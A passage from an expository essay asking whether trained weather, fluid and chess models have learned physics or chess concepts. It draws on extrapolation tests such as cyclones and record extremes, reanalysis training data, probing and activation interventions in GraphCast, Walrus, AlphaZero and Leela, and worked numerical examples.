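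Some scaffolds leave more to the data than others. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and others, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design, trained it on orbits, and recovered the law of gravitation from it. Those laws of motion describe how a force changes a body's motion but not how strong gravity is at a given distance, so the network contributed a law and not just a few numbers. Liu and colleagues' two-position network leaves about as much to the data as Lemos's, while Freeborn's Mars program leaves about as little as the heated-rod model with its three fitted weights.

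The finished Mars program, with Kepler's geometry built in, relates the shape of the orbit to the positions in the sky, and it would do so just as well if training had found the geometry too. Someone who judges understanding by structure can therefore grant it a limited grasp of the orbit while giving Kepler most of the credit. Freeborn says it is debatable whether this is understanding in a deep learning system or in a larger system with a good deal built in. He suggests that a more general program might start with a wider family of curves and select the right kind itself. The program would then choose the ellipse, though people would still have chosen the family.

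## Whether fluid and weather models have learned physics

Like Freeborn with his Mars program, the makers of fluid and weather models write part of the model themselves and fit the rest to data, but the proportions vary widely. In some models, people wrote almost all of the physics, while others have no hand-written equations of motion, so any physics in them must have come from training.

### From written physics to learned physics

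Engineers call the approximate turbulence formula in an ordinary flow solver a closure. It stands in for eddies too small for the grid, which in wind over a city can be only millimetres across. The Smagorinsky model treats these eddies as extra friction:

extra viscosity = (C × grid spacing)² × shear.

If the grid spacing is 10 metres, the wind changes by 0.1 metres per second over each metre, and C is 0.17, the extra viscosity is 0.29 square metres per second, nearly twenty thousand times the viscosity of air. The idea is sound, since small eddies do mix fast air with slow air, but no single value of C works for every flow. About 0.17 suits turbulence that looks the same in all directions. For flow along a channel, engineers usually prefer about 0.1, which makes the extra viscosity roughly a third as large.

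Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FAST-ML*, trained only the closure of a simple hurricane model that follows two quantities, the storm's maximum wind v and the moistness of its core m, which runs from 0 to 1. The moistness changes in proportion to

(1 − m)v − χSm.

The first part is moistening by wind over the sea. The second is drying by outside air, where S measures how strongly the surrounding winds push that air into the core and χ measures how dry it is. If v is 40 and χS is 10, the two parts balance at m = 0.8. Doubling χS lowers the balance to 0.67, and because the storm's energy supply depends on m³, it falls by about 42%. So a forecast depends heavily on two numbers that the original model calculated with simplified formulas. Xiao and colleagues trained a network to estimate them from maps of the surrounding atmosphere and left the other equations alone. At 60 hours this cut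 the forecast error by about 31% and nearly halved the rate of false alarms about rapid strengthening.

NeuralGCM, a model of the whole atmosphere, relies more on data. A conventional solver, called a dynamical core, computes the large-scale flow, and a neural network handles everything the grid misses, including clouds. As Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends*, its makers trained the network on the difference between the core's output and records of past weather, using runs of six hours to five days.

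Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes the state of the global atmosphere and returns the state six hours later. That output becomes the next input, so a four-day forecast takes 16 steps. People chose the variables, the time step and the mesh of 40,962 points on which the network does its internal calculations, but nobody wrote in Newton's second law or the conservation of energy. GraphCast has no dynamical core, the part of a conventional weather model that solves equations based on such laws.

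### Learning from a reanalysis

GraphCast and NeuralGCM learned mostly from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by ECMWF. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, so ECMWF fills them by running a physics-based weather model over past dates and repeatedly correcting it to fit the observations. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) describe the corrections as relatively small in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* If the winds in ERA5 obey a law of motion, they do so partly because programmers wrote that law into ECMWF's model.

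GraphCast therefore gets its knowledge from both ECMWF's programmers and the atmosphere itself. Where the programmers were right about the atmosphere, nobody can tell which of the two a network learned from. The knowledge can still be the network's own, as a pupil's can be after learning from a teacher. But when GraphCast reproduces a law that ECMWF's model contains, it has not necessarily found anything beyond what the programmers built into that model.

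A network can also reproduce errors in its training data. ERA5 is too coarse to represent the centre of an intense cyclone. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) notes that in seven violent storms, ERA5's lowest pressures were more than 40 hectopascals (hPa) too high. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa, so this is a large error, and a network that imitated ERA5 perfectly would repeat it. Better data seem to help. WeatherNext Cyclones trained on a database of historical storms as well as global weather maps. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it forecast track, intensity and size at least a day further ahead than leading operational models with the same accuracy.

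Some evidence suggests that training on ERA5 also gives models something that physics-based models lack. Physics-based climate models have long predicted too much warming high above the tropics, an error that researchers link to their formulas for convection, the rising of warm, moist air. Rucker and colleagues compared such models with NeuralGCM and with ACE2, a fully learned model, from 1981 to 2014. All the models received the real sea temperatures, but NeuralGCM and ACE2 reproduced the observed warming high above the tropics much better. The observations in ERA5 probably contained information about convection that the hand-made formulas had missed, and training on short weather forecasts was enough to extract some of it.

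### Pushing on the atmosphere

One way to test whether a model has learned physics is to give it a situation that never occurs but whose outcome can be predicted from theory. Hakim and Masanam did this with Pangu-Weather, another fully learned model, in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023). They added a single disturbance to a steady, averaged atmosphere.

In one experiment, they altered only the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about five and a half kilometres up, in air that was otherwise at rest. Away from the equator, air that starts to flow towards low pressure turns because the Earth rotates, until it blows along the lines of equal pressure at a speed of

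wind = g × slope of the pressure surface ÷ f,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and f, the effect of rotation, is about 0.0001 per second in middle latitudes. A slope of 100 metres in 1,000 kilometres gives a wind of roughly 10 metres per second. Pangu-Weather produced winds that moved into balance with the pressure over about six hours. When Hakim and Masanam added a steady source of heat in the tropics instead, they got the pattern of winds that theory predicts near the heating, with waves spreading towards the poles. Other local disturbances grew into a realistic hurricane and a realistic mid-latitude storm.

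None of these starting points resembled the training data, so a table of past weather maps would have been of little use. The network must have stored something about how one part of the atmosphere affects another, though how exact it is depends on the forecast. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) examined ordinary Pangu-Weather forecasts up to five days ahead and found that the winds and the pressure maps became less consistent with each other as the forecast went on. The part of the wind that departs from balance was also too weak, which matters because that part goes with rising air and rain.

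Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, compared FuXi, a learned model, with WRF, a widely used physics-based model. For each of 12 cyclones, they used FuXi to search for the small change in starting temperatures and winds that would most alter the forecast five days later. They then made the same changes in WRF, where they also grew faster than random ones. So the two models are, to some extent, sensitive to the same changes. Imitation of typical weather would explain an accurate forecast more easily than it explains this shared sensitivity. Pu and colleagues left moisture out of the changes because learned models still handle it poorly.

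A much longer run exposes a different weakness. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) describes what happened when researchers let Pangu-Weather continue for two years. In the second year, the air about a kilometre and a half up was 8.4 degrees too cold, and the difference between Arctic summer and winter had shrunk from 28.4 degrees to 5.7. Yet the model still obeyed one law closely. Cold air is denser than warm air, so a cold layer must be thinner. If the whole layer between 1,000 and 500 hPa cools by 8.4 degrees, its thickness should fall by

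29.3 × 8.4 × ln 2 ≈ 170 metres,

where 29.3 comes from the gas constant of air and gravity. The top of the layer had dropped by 152 metres. The network kept temperature and pressure consistent with each other while it lost the seasons. It is hardly a fair complaint about a model built for forecasts of a few days, but it does show that a network can contain one physical relationship without containing the others that a textbook would put beside it.

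### Storms that nobody put in the training data

Many people would expect a model that has learned the physics of weak storms to predict strong ones too. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a network called FourCastNet on five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015. They trained five networks on each version, from different random starting parameters. One version was complete. Another left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed about a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. To check that any failure was not simply due to having less data, they also made a version that left out a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong cyclones.

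The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressures fell below 970 hPa in ERA5. Networks trained on complete or randomly thinned data forecast the storms fairly well. The pressures forecast by networks trained without strong cyclones barely fell below 980 hPa. These networks did worst when the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, because they predicted that it would weaken. All the networks were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather, so the usual scores would not have revealed this failure.

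The inward force that keeps air circling a storm is mostly V²/r per kilogram, where V is the wind speed and r the distance from the centre. The square makes it hard to extrapolate to stronger winds. At 50 kilometres, V²/r is 0.008 newtons per kilogram for a wind of 20 metres per second, 0.018 for 30 and 0.072 for 60. A straight line through the first two values would predict 0.048 for the third, which is a third too low. A modeller who knows that the force depends on the square of the speed would avoid this error. FourCastNet apparently had not learned a rule as good as that. Even with the complete data, its forecasts did not satisfy the balance of forces within about 200 kilometres of the centre.

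The last two versions of the training data each left out strong cyclones from only one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The networks trained on them did much better, predicting that every test storm in the missing ocean would strengthen, with many forecasts well below 970 hPa. Sun and colleagues had not expected this, because the inputs contain information about location. Deep storms outside the tropics, which were in all the training data, had not helped, presumably because they work differently.

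The storm that hit Dubai in April 2024 seems to fit this pattern. It dropped 60 millimetres of rain around the city in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33. GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found many similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the northern hemisphere data. They argue that the models applied what they had learned from those storms to Dubai, a process the paper calls translocation, and found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would settle the question but would cost too much, so the researchers relied on smaller experiments. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the rain quite accurately.

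In an essay about the cyclone experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat the question of unseen storms as partly a question of whether AI can "actually learn and understand". The results indicate fairly clearly that what these networks learned is tied to a range of intensity but not to a place. It is therefore more general than a record of local weather, but limited in the same way as Chollet's hashtable, which is tied to a range of temperature.

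### Breaking records

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most researchers wait for unfamiliar cases to occur naturally. For *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified every heat, cold and wind record set in 2020, comparing each place and calendar month with the years 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, though one heatwave can break thousands. GraphCast and FuXi generally beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast on ordinary days, but on the records the physics-based forecast beat them and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time. The learned models underestimated records more when the margin over the old record was larger. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation, whereas equations of motion apply in the same way beyond a historical record.

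Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect forecaster. Developers often train such networks to minimise the average squared error, which is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 degrees and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38 or 44. The best single forecast is 41, so anyone who looks only at the record-breaking days will find that it is always three degrees too low. If the possible outcomes are 38 and 50, the forecast is 44 and the shortfall is six degrees, so the error grows with the margin by which the record is broken.

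Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Beyond the record*. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated it and also checked the cases in which the forecast, not the weather, broke a record. The physics-based forecast still did better. But Zhang and colleagues had compared the learned models with ERA5 and the physics-based model with ECMWF's own operational analysis of the weather. When Van Velthoven and colleagues judged all the models against the same reference, which model did better on temperature records depended on the reference they used. For wind records, the physics-based forecast had smaller intensity errors with either reference.

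They also tested four newer learned systems that produce a range of possible outcomes instead of an average. In two-day forecasts of records in 2022, all four beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, by 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold. Three were also better for wind, but the fourth was 29% worse. Much of the improvement for heat came from fewer false alarms. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached a stronger conclusion about heat and confirmed it with weather station measurements.

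Several of these disagreements are about scoring. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the models contain similar amounts of information and that their ranking depends on how heavily a score penalizes false alarms compared with misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after a common statistical correction, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

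The replies weaken the claim that learned models can't go beyond their records, but they don't undermine the FourCastNet experiment, because the networks that succeeded and failed there had the same objective and differed only in their data. The two findings are also compatible, since a record temperature in one place may be ordinary in another, and a network trained on global data has probably learned from hotter places.

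### What 178 cyclones can show

Cyclones are a useful test because a storm's track, its strength and the consistency between its parts can be assessed separately. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three learned systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 storms, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They ran about 50 forecasts per model for each storm and scored how much probability the forecasts placed around the storm's actual position.

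In 2025 FGN, the best of the learned systems, beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, and GenCast beat it on 78%. Both also mapped the locations of the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. But both predicted peak winds that were too weak, even though their makers had trained them further on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger storms than ERA5.

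The most interesting result for the question of physics is that FGN and GenCast learned how wind and pressure are related in cyclones. Strong cyclones have low central pressure and high winds. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the storms by each quantity, which removes the effect of any general tendency to predict weak storms. The correlation between the rankings was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. FGN learned this relationship even though its training objective scores each variable at each location separately and so doesn't directly reward matching winds to pressures.

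Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this doesn't demonstrate a mechanism. A rank correlation would be just as high if every wind were 20% too low, and a network could learn that the two quantities are correlated without learning anything like the balance of forces. But the result is evidence against the idea that such a network learned only how each quantity behaves by itself.

### A warmer ocean

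Researchers can test NeuralGCM on a climate that nobody has observed. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by one, two, three or four degrees. In most places, that temperature rarely varies by more than two degrees from year to year, so the three- and four-degree cases are well outside the training data.

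In seven physics-based models under four degrees of warming, the air near the ground warmed by 1.05 degrees for each degree at the sea surface. In 36-year runs of NeuralGCM, it warmed by 0.97 degrees per degree when the sea was two degrees warmer and by 0.75 when the sea was four degrees warmer. Rainfall rose by about 4.1% per degree in NeuralGCM, against 3.4% in the physics-based models. The pattern of warming through the lower atmosphere was also broadly similar.

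Higher up, NeuralGCM wrongly moved the southern jet stream towards the equator, whereas physics-based models move it towards the pole. The air above the tropics, around the boundary with the stratosphere, also cooled far too much. Chen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. During the years that ERA5 covers, the surface warmed while the lower stratosphere cooled, mainly because carbon dioxide rose and ozone fell. NeuralGCM has neither gas as an input, so it could learn that the two changes go together but not why. It still cools the stratosphere in an experiment where only the sea warms.

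The successes are harder to attribute to learning, because NeuralGCM's solver for large-scale motion is hand-written and still works in a warmer world. No one knows whether the seven models are right, either, so agreement with them shows only a match with what experts currently believe about a sea four degrees warmer.

### Changing the activity inside

A network's behaviour alone doesn't show how it gets its results, so some researchers have begun to alter its internal activity. Walrus is a foundation model for physics, a single large network trained broadly enough to be used for many kinds of physical simulation. In *Physics Steering*, Fear (2025) recorded Walrus's internal activity for contrasting flows, such as flows with and without vortices, and took the difference. Adding that difference to the network's activity during a new simulation produced vortices, and subtracting it removed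 them. The same method strengthened or weakened diffusion and made simulations run faster or slower.

Walrus therefore has internal quantities that correspond to things in a physics textbook and help produce its output. A probe alone could not show this. A stricter test would check the size of a change as well as its direction. In the heated rod example, doubling how readily the material spreads heat should change the weights from 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 to exactly 0.4, 0.2, 0.4. If Fear's diffusion control changed a flow by the amount the equations require, that would be good evidence that the network had learned how diffusion affects a flow as well as the concept of diffusion.

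Gu and Last audited GraphCast in more detail. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern with the same method. To label a feature, Gu and Last looked for the atmospheric quantity that was most unusual wherever the feature was active.

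One feature had no such meaning. When Gu and Last shifted all the weather a quarter of the way round the globe, the feature stayed at the same points of GraphCast's mesh. Removing it raised the error of 48-hour forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa surface by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing another feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference.

The mesh feature doesn't necessarily mean that GraphCast relies on something other than physics, because hand-written solvers also use many quantities that describe the calculation rather than the air. One common type of solver first computes velocities that ignore pressure. No real fluid has these velocities, but deleting them would ruin the solver's forecasts. Gu and Last suggest that the mesh feature may help carry information between regions, although a first test did not support this.

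Other features had a physical meaning. In seven rapidly strengthening cyclones, Gu and Last reduced one feature associated with convection, or one associated with low-level vorticity (the spin of the air near the surface), to its level on days without a storm. This shrank the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for vorticity, compared with under 0.1 hPa for control features that were active equally often around the world. But the controls are a limited comparison, because inside the storms they were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so there was little activity to remove.

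They also tried to correct GraphCast's tendency to predict storms that are too weak. Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, but only when they chose the best strength for each storm in hindsight. In Typhoon Haishen, a factor of 1.5 halved the error and a factor of 3 more than tripled it. When they set the strength for each storm using the other six, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unmodified forecast. The vorticity feature, tested the same way, gave a median error of 2.5 hPa. Adding the average shortfall from the other storms to the forecast did slightly better, at 2.3 hPa, and required no knowledge of the network's internals.

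GraphCast has an internal quantity related to spin, and increasing it strengthens storms fairly reliably across seven cases. The convection feature also affects storms, but its effect depends on the rest of the network's state. This looks more like the fractured understanding that Freeborn expects of trained networks than like an encoded set of equations.

### The same tests for models written by hand

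Hand-written models can also fail outside the conditions people tuned them for. The Smagorinsky formula, for example, fails beside a smooth wall. The strong shear there makes it add a lot of friction, even though the wall suppresses the eddies that the friction is supposed to represent. Engineers have to add a correction that switches the formula off near the wall.

Full physics-based models of weather and climate also fail. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. The learned systems all came closer to the observed number, though there were only 28 such records and some of the ensemble's excess may come from a mismatch between its climate and ERA5's. Rucker and colleagues found that physics-based climate models overestimated the growth of extreme heat in the American Midwest. Neither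 these models nor the learned ones reproduced the drying of the American Southwest. In the northern mid-latitudes, the fully learned ACE2, which has no equations of motion, matched the warming at different heights better than NeuralGCM, which includes them.

Failing outside familiar conditions does not prove that a model contains no physics, because ECMWF's solver, which is built on physical laws, fails there too. The solver's failures are easier to trace, however. In a hand-written model, people know which parts come from general laws and which are fitted approximations, so they have a good idea of where to look, as ECMWF's scientists did with the misplaced showers. When GraphCast's cyclones were too weak, Gu and Last had to search the network for something to adjust, and the feature labelled convection turned out to be the wrong one.

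## Whether chess engines have concepts of chess

All chess programs do the same job, but programmers wrote every rule of thumb in some of them, while others are networks trained from random starting numbers. Chess also has many concepts with fairly exact definitions, such as a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far end of the board. Programmers have written many of these definitions as code, so researchers who look inside a trained network know what to look for.

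An engine might contain a quantity that rises and falls with some feature of the position, such as the safety of the king. The evidence that the engine has a concept of that feature would be stronger if changing the quantity changed the engine's moves, and stronger still if the quantity kept its meaning in unfamiliar positions.

### A two-move search

Suppose White can take a pawn with the queen or bring out a knight, and Black has two replies to each move. The evaluation scores the final positions in pawns, with positive numbers good for White. If the queen takes the pawn, Black can take the queen, which leaves White at 1 − 9 = −8, or play elsewhere, which leaves White at 1. After the knight move, the two replies lead to 0.3 and 0.1. Black will choose the lower score each time, so

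queen takes pawn: min(−8, 1) = −8

knight comes out: min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1.

White chooses the higher of these and moves the knight. An engine that evaluated the board straight after its own move would have taken the pawn. That a queen shouldn't take a defended pawn follows from the search, given the rules and the piece values, so nobody had to write it down.

Search can therefore make up for knowledge missing from the evaluation. Conversely, a program that plays well without searching must have in its parameters some of the information a search would have found.

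### Where the knowledge came from

People supplied nearly all the chess knowledge in Deep Blue. They designed the evaluation and did most of the tuning, and other engines followed the same approach for about a decade, according to *PAWN* (2026). When such an engine keeps its king sheltered, it is because somebody wrote a term for king safety.

Stockfish, for years the strongest engine, worked like this up to version 11. *Chess AI* (2021) describes how version 12 added a small neural network, which Stockfish's developers trained to predict the score that the old evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. In the example above, the old evaluation gives 1 for the position just after the queen takes the pawn, but a search gives −8. The network has to learn to output something near −8 without searching, so its parameters come to reflect that Black can take the queen, which the old evaluation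 left to the search. People still wrote the evaluation and search that produced the training scores, much as they wrote the physics model behind the ERA5 weather data.

The network takes about twice as long per position as the old evaluation but is more accurate. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) discusses a position from a match in which Stockfish 8 lost heavily to AlphaZero. AlphaZero was a pawn down, and Stockfish 8's evaluation gave too little weight to what AlphaZero had in return. Stockfish 12 and 14, which use trained evaluations, score the position as level.

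Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. *PAWN* gives 2747 for the original Stockfish and 3692 for version 18. A difference of 945 implies an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(945/400)) ≈ 0.004 points per game,

or less than half a point in a hundred games. Better search accounts for part of this improvement, so the trained evaluation can't take all the credit.

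Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared in 2017, had no hand-written evaluation. Its network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses both. It makes many short explorations instead of examining every reply to a fixed depth, and it explores moves more often if they have a high policy probability or have led to good values so far.

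AlphaZero starts with random parameters and plays against itself. If 600 of 800 explorations in some position begin with the same move, training pushes the policy towards giving that move a probability of 75%. It also pushes the value towards the result of the game. The search corrects some of the network's mistakes, so the search's choices stay slightly better than the network's own, and the network keeps learning from them. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that uses the same method, and its recent networks are transformers.

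### What people still built in

DeepMind described this line of work as starting from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that people had built in a good deal. Programmers wrote the tree search, which the system did not learn through training. They also supplied the rules, the layout of the board and convolutional layers, which apply the same calculation across the board and so assume that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. For Go, they used the fact that rotating the board makes no difference, but they left this out for chess, where rotation matters. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no built-in rules or tree search, and Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go.

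*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network whose designers gave it similar help. The network's input indicates which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. The input also always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn that White and Black follow the same principles. The program blocks illegal moves.

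AlphaZero had human help, but that help did not include the knowledge that an exposed king is dangerous or that a pawn can be worth giving up. Although the rules settle such questions in principle, having the facts is not the same as having worked out what follows from them, as Turing pointed out. AlphaZero worked out those consequences through self-play.

### Concepts that appear during training

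*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) looked for human concepts in the network at each stage of training. The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested for the individual terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 concepts of their own. They trained linear probes to predict each concept from AlphaZero's internal activity in positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer and for many saved copies of the network over a million training steps.

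Many concepts began to be readable around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing fast. By 64,000 steps, a probe could predict Stockfish 8's overall score from the middle layers with an R² above 0.75. Early in training, the concept that best predicted AlphaZero's own value output was mainly material, the count of pieces on each side. King safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run gave very similar results.

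AlphaZero trained without human games, so it didn't copy these concepts from people. Many were easier to read from the network's activity than from the raw board, which suggests the network was computing something relevant to them. The probes failed on some concepts, especially ones about pawns.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe disagreed most with Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for the capture, because its search will find it. AlphaZero's network apparently does account for it, so here too the trained evaluation does some of the work of a search.

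McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlations, so AlphaZero might not use these quantities to choose its moves.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, are more sceptical. They probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at about grandmaster level without search. Probes on its early layers detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but by layer 15 accuracy had usually fallen to 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers think in an "alien" way. A less dramatic explanation is that the transformer uses these concepts as intermediate steps, as McGrath and colleagues suggested of AlphaZero when they saw some concepts fade in its later layers. A layer that is about to output a move may no longer need to represent control of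 the centre separately.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless. With the most accurate kind of probe, recognition of the six concepts fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points, with the biggest drop for knight outposts, from 84% to 72%. They take this as a sign of memorised patterns, but they had trained the probes on ordinary positions, so the probes may have failed to carry over even where the network's concepts did. The network's play is stronger evidence of memorisation, because its strength falls close to amateur level in Chess960, whereas a human grandmaster who can't use memorised openings is still a very strong player.

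### Looking ahead inside the network

Jenner and colleagues intervened on Leela's network as well as probing it. They switched off the external search, so the network had to choose its move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn must take it, and then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square. The researchers slightly altered each puzzle, choosing a change that greatly affected Leela's answer but had little effect on a weaker network's. They then ran Leela's network on the original puzzle and, at one layer, replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered version. If the network's answer depended only on how the current position looks, there would be no special reason for h4 to matter, since the rook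 won't arrive there until White's next turn.

Replacing the numbers for the square of that future move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right answer by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the numbers for the most important other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The researchers also found a component, called an attention head, that often carries information from the square of White's next move back to the square of the current move. Setting a single number in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict White's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

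So the network represents moves that haven't happened and uses them to choose its next move. But the evidence comes from hard puzzles, which Jenner and colleagues selected because the puzzles seemed to require looking ahead. The researchers did not work out the procedure the network follows, or test whether it compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025) took up that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh ahead, counting both players' moves, though the probe for the seventh was not very accurate. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found was most important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less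 important in other patterns. The network's look-ahead is therefore somewhat fractured, as Freeborn expects of trained networks, whereas a programmer would write one search procedure for all of these cases.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions an attention head in a small network called Maia-3 that suppresses aimless knight moves. It also describes Adam Karvonen's work on a network that was trained only on lists of moves but learned to represent the board and use that representation, as Othello-GPT did.

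### Right answers that the network discards

Look-ahead inside a network doesn't guarantee a good move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. About 87% of them involved a sacrifice, and in most cases the network finally chose a quiet move instead.

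The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and future moves still affected the output. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed, but it no longer solved 129 others.

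The network's mistakes on the forgotten puzzles don't seem to come from its makers rewarding safe play. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these puzzles, and on average it gave the right move 93% of its visits, so training on those positions would have taught the network the right answer. The positions probably never came up in training, and a preference for safe play that works well in ordinary games carried over to positions where it does harm. With enough search, the full engine does find the right moves.

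In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a similar mistake by a newer Leela network. White could checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a different check 35.8%. The researchers traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to a defensive consideration involving one of White's pawns.

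They also tested what individual features respond to. They labelled one feature as marking enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. This label was correct 97% of the times the feature was active, and the feature was active in 87% of such cases. Another feature, for squares where the enemy queen threatens mate, matched its label 67% of the time and was active in only 10% of such cases. The network probably spreads that second idea over many narrower features, whereas a programmer would write one definition.

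### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

All of these studies started from ideas that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that people might not have. They looked for directions in the network's activity that corresponded to a whole plan in the search, not just to a feature of one position. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and activity recorded from AlphaZero's games described it better than activity from human games did.

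Four grandmasters then each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The tests were small, with 12 puzzles each for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who improved by one puzzle. Across all four players, correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. No comparison group took both tests without the lesson, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

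The players' comments make it more plausible that they learned something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move slightly weakens Black's king, which in one line allows White to sacrifice the queen. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what it achieved.

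Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess. They think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas and when it applies them. Even so, a grandmaster who does better on new positions after studying a few examples has learned something more general than the examples. This counts against the suggestion that AlphaZero had only stored good moves for particular positions.

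### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side can't be beaten because the stronger side can't break through. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes an extreme example, the Penrose position. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's four pawns, a lead of 29 points on the usual piece values. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind Black's own pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares.

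Most club players could see that the position was a draw once they stopped counting pieces. Stockfish misjudged it, and its score for White became even worse when the researchers put the white king in the centre, although the position was still a draw. Freeborn's stability test would detect this kind of failure, because the king's new placement altered the engine's score without changing the correct answer.

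Searching deeper doesn't necessarily help with a fortress. If every position at the end of the search scores 7, every minimum and maximum on the way back is also 7, at any depth. The engine would need some way to recognise that nothing will ever change.

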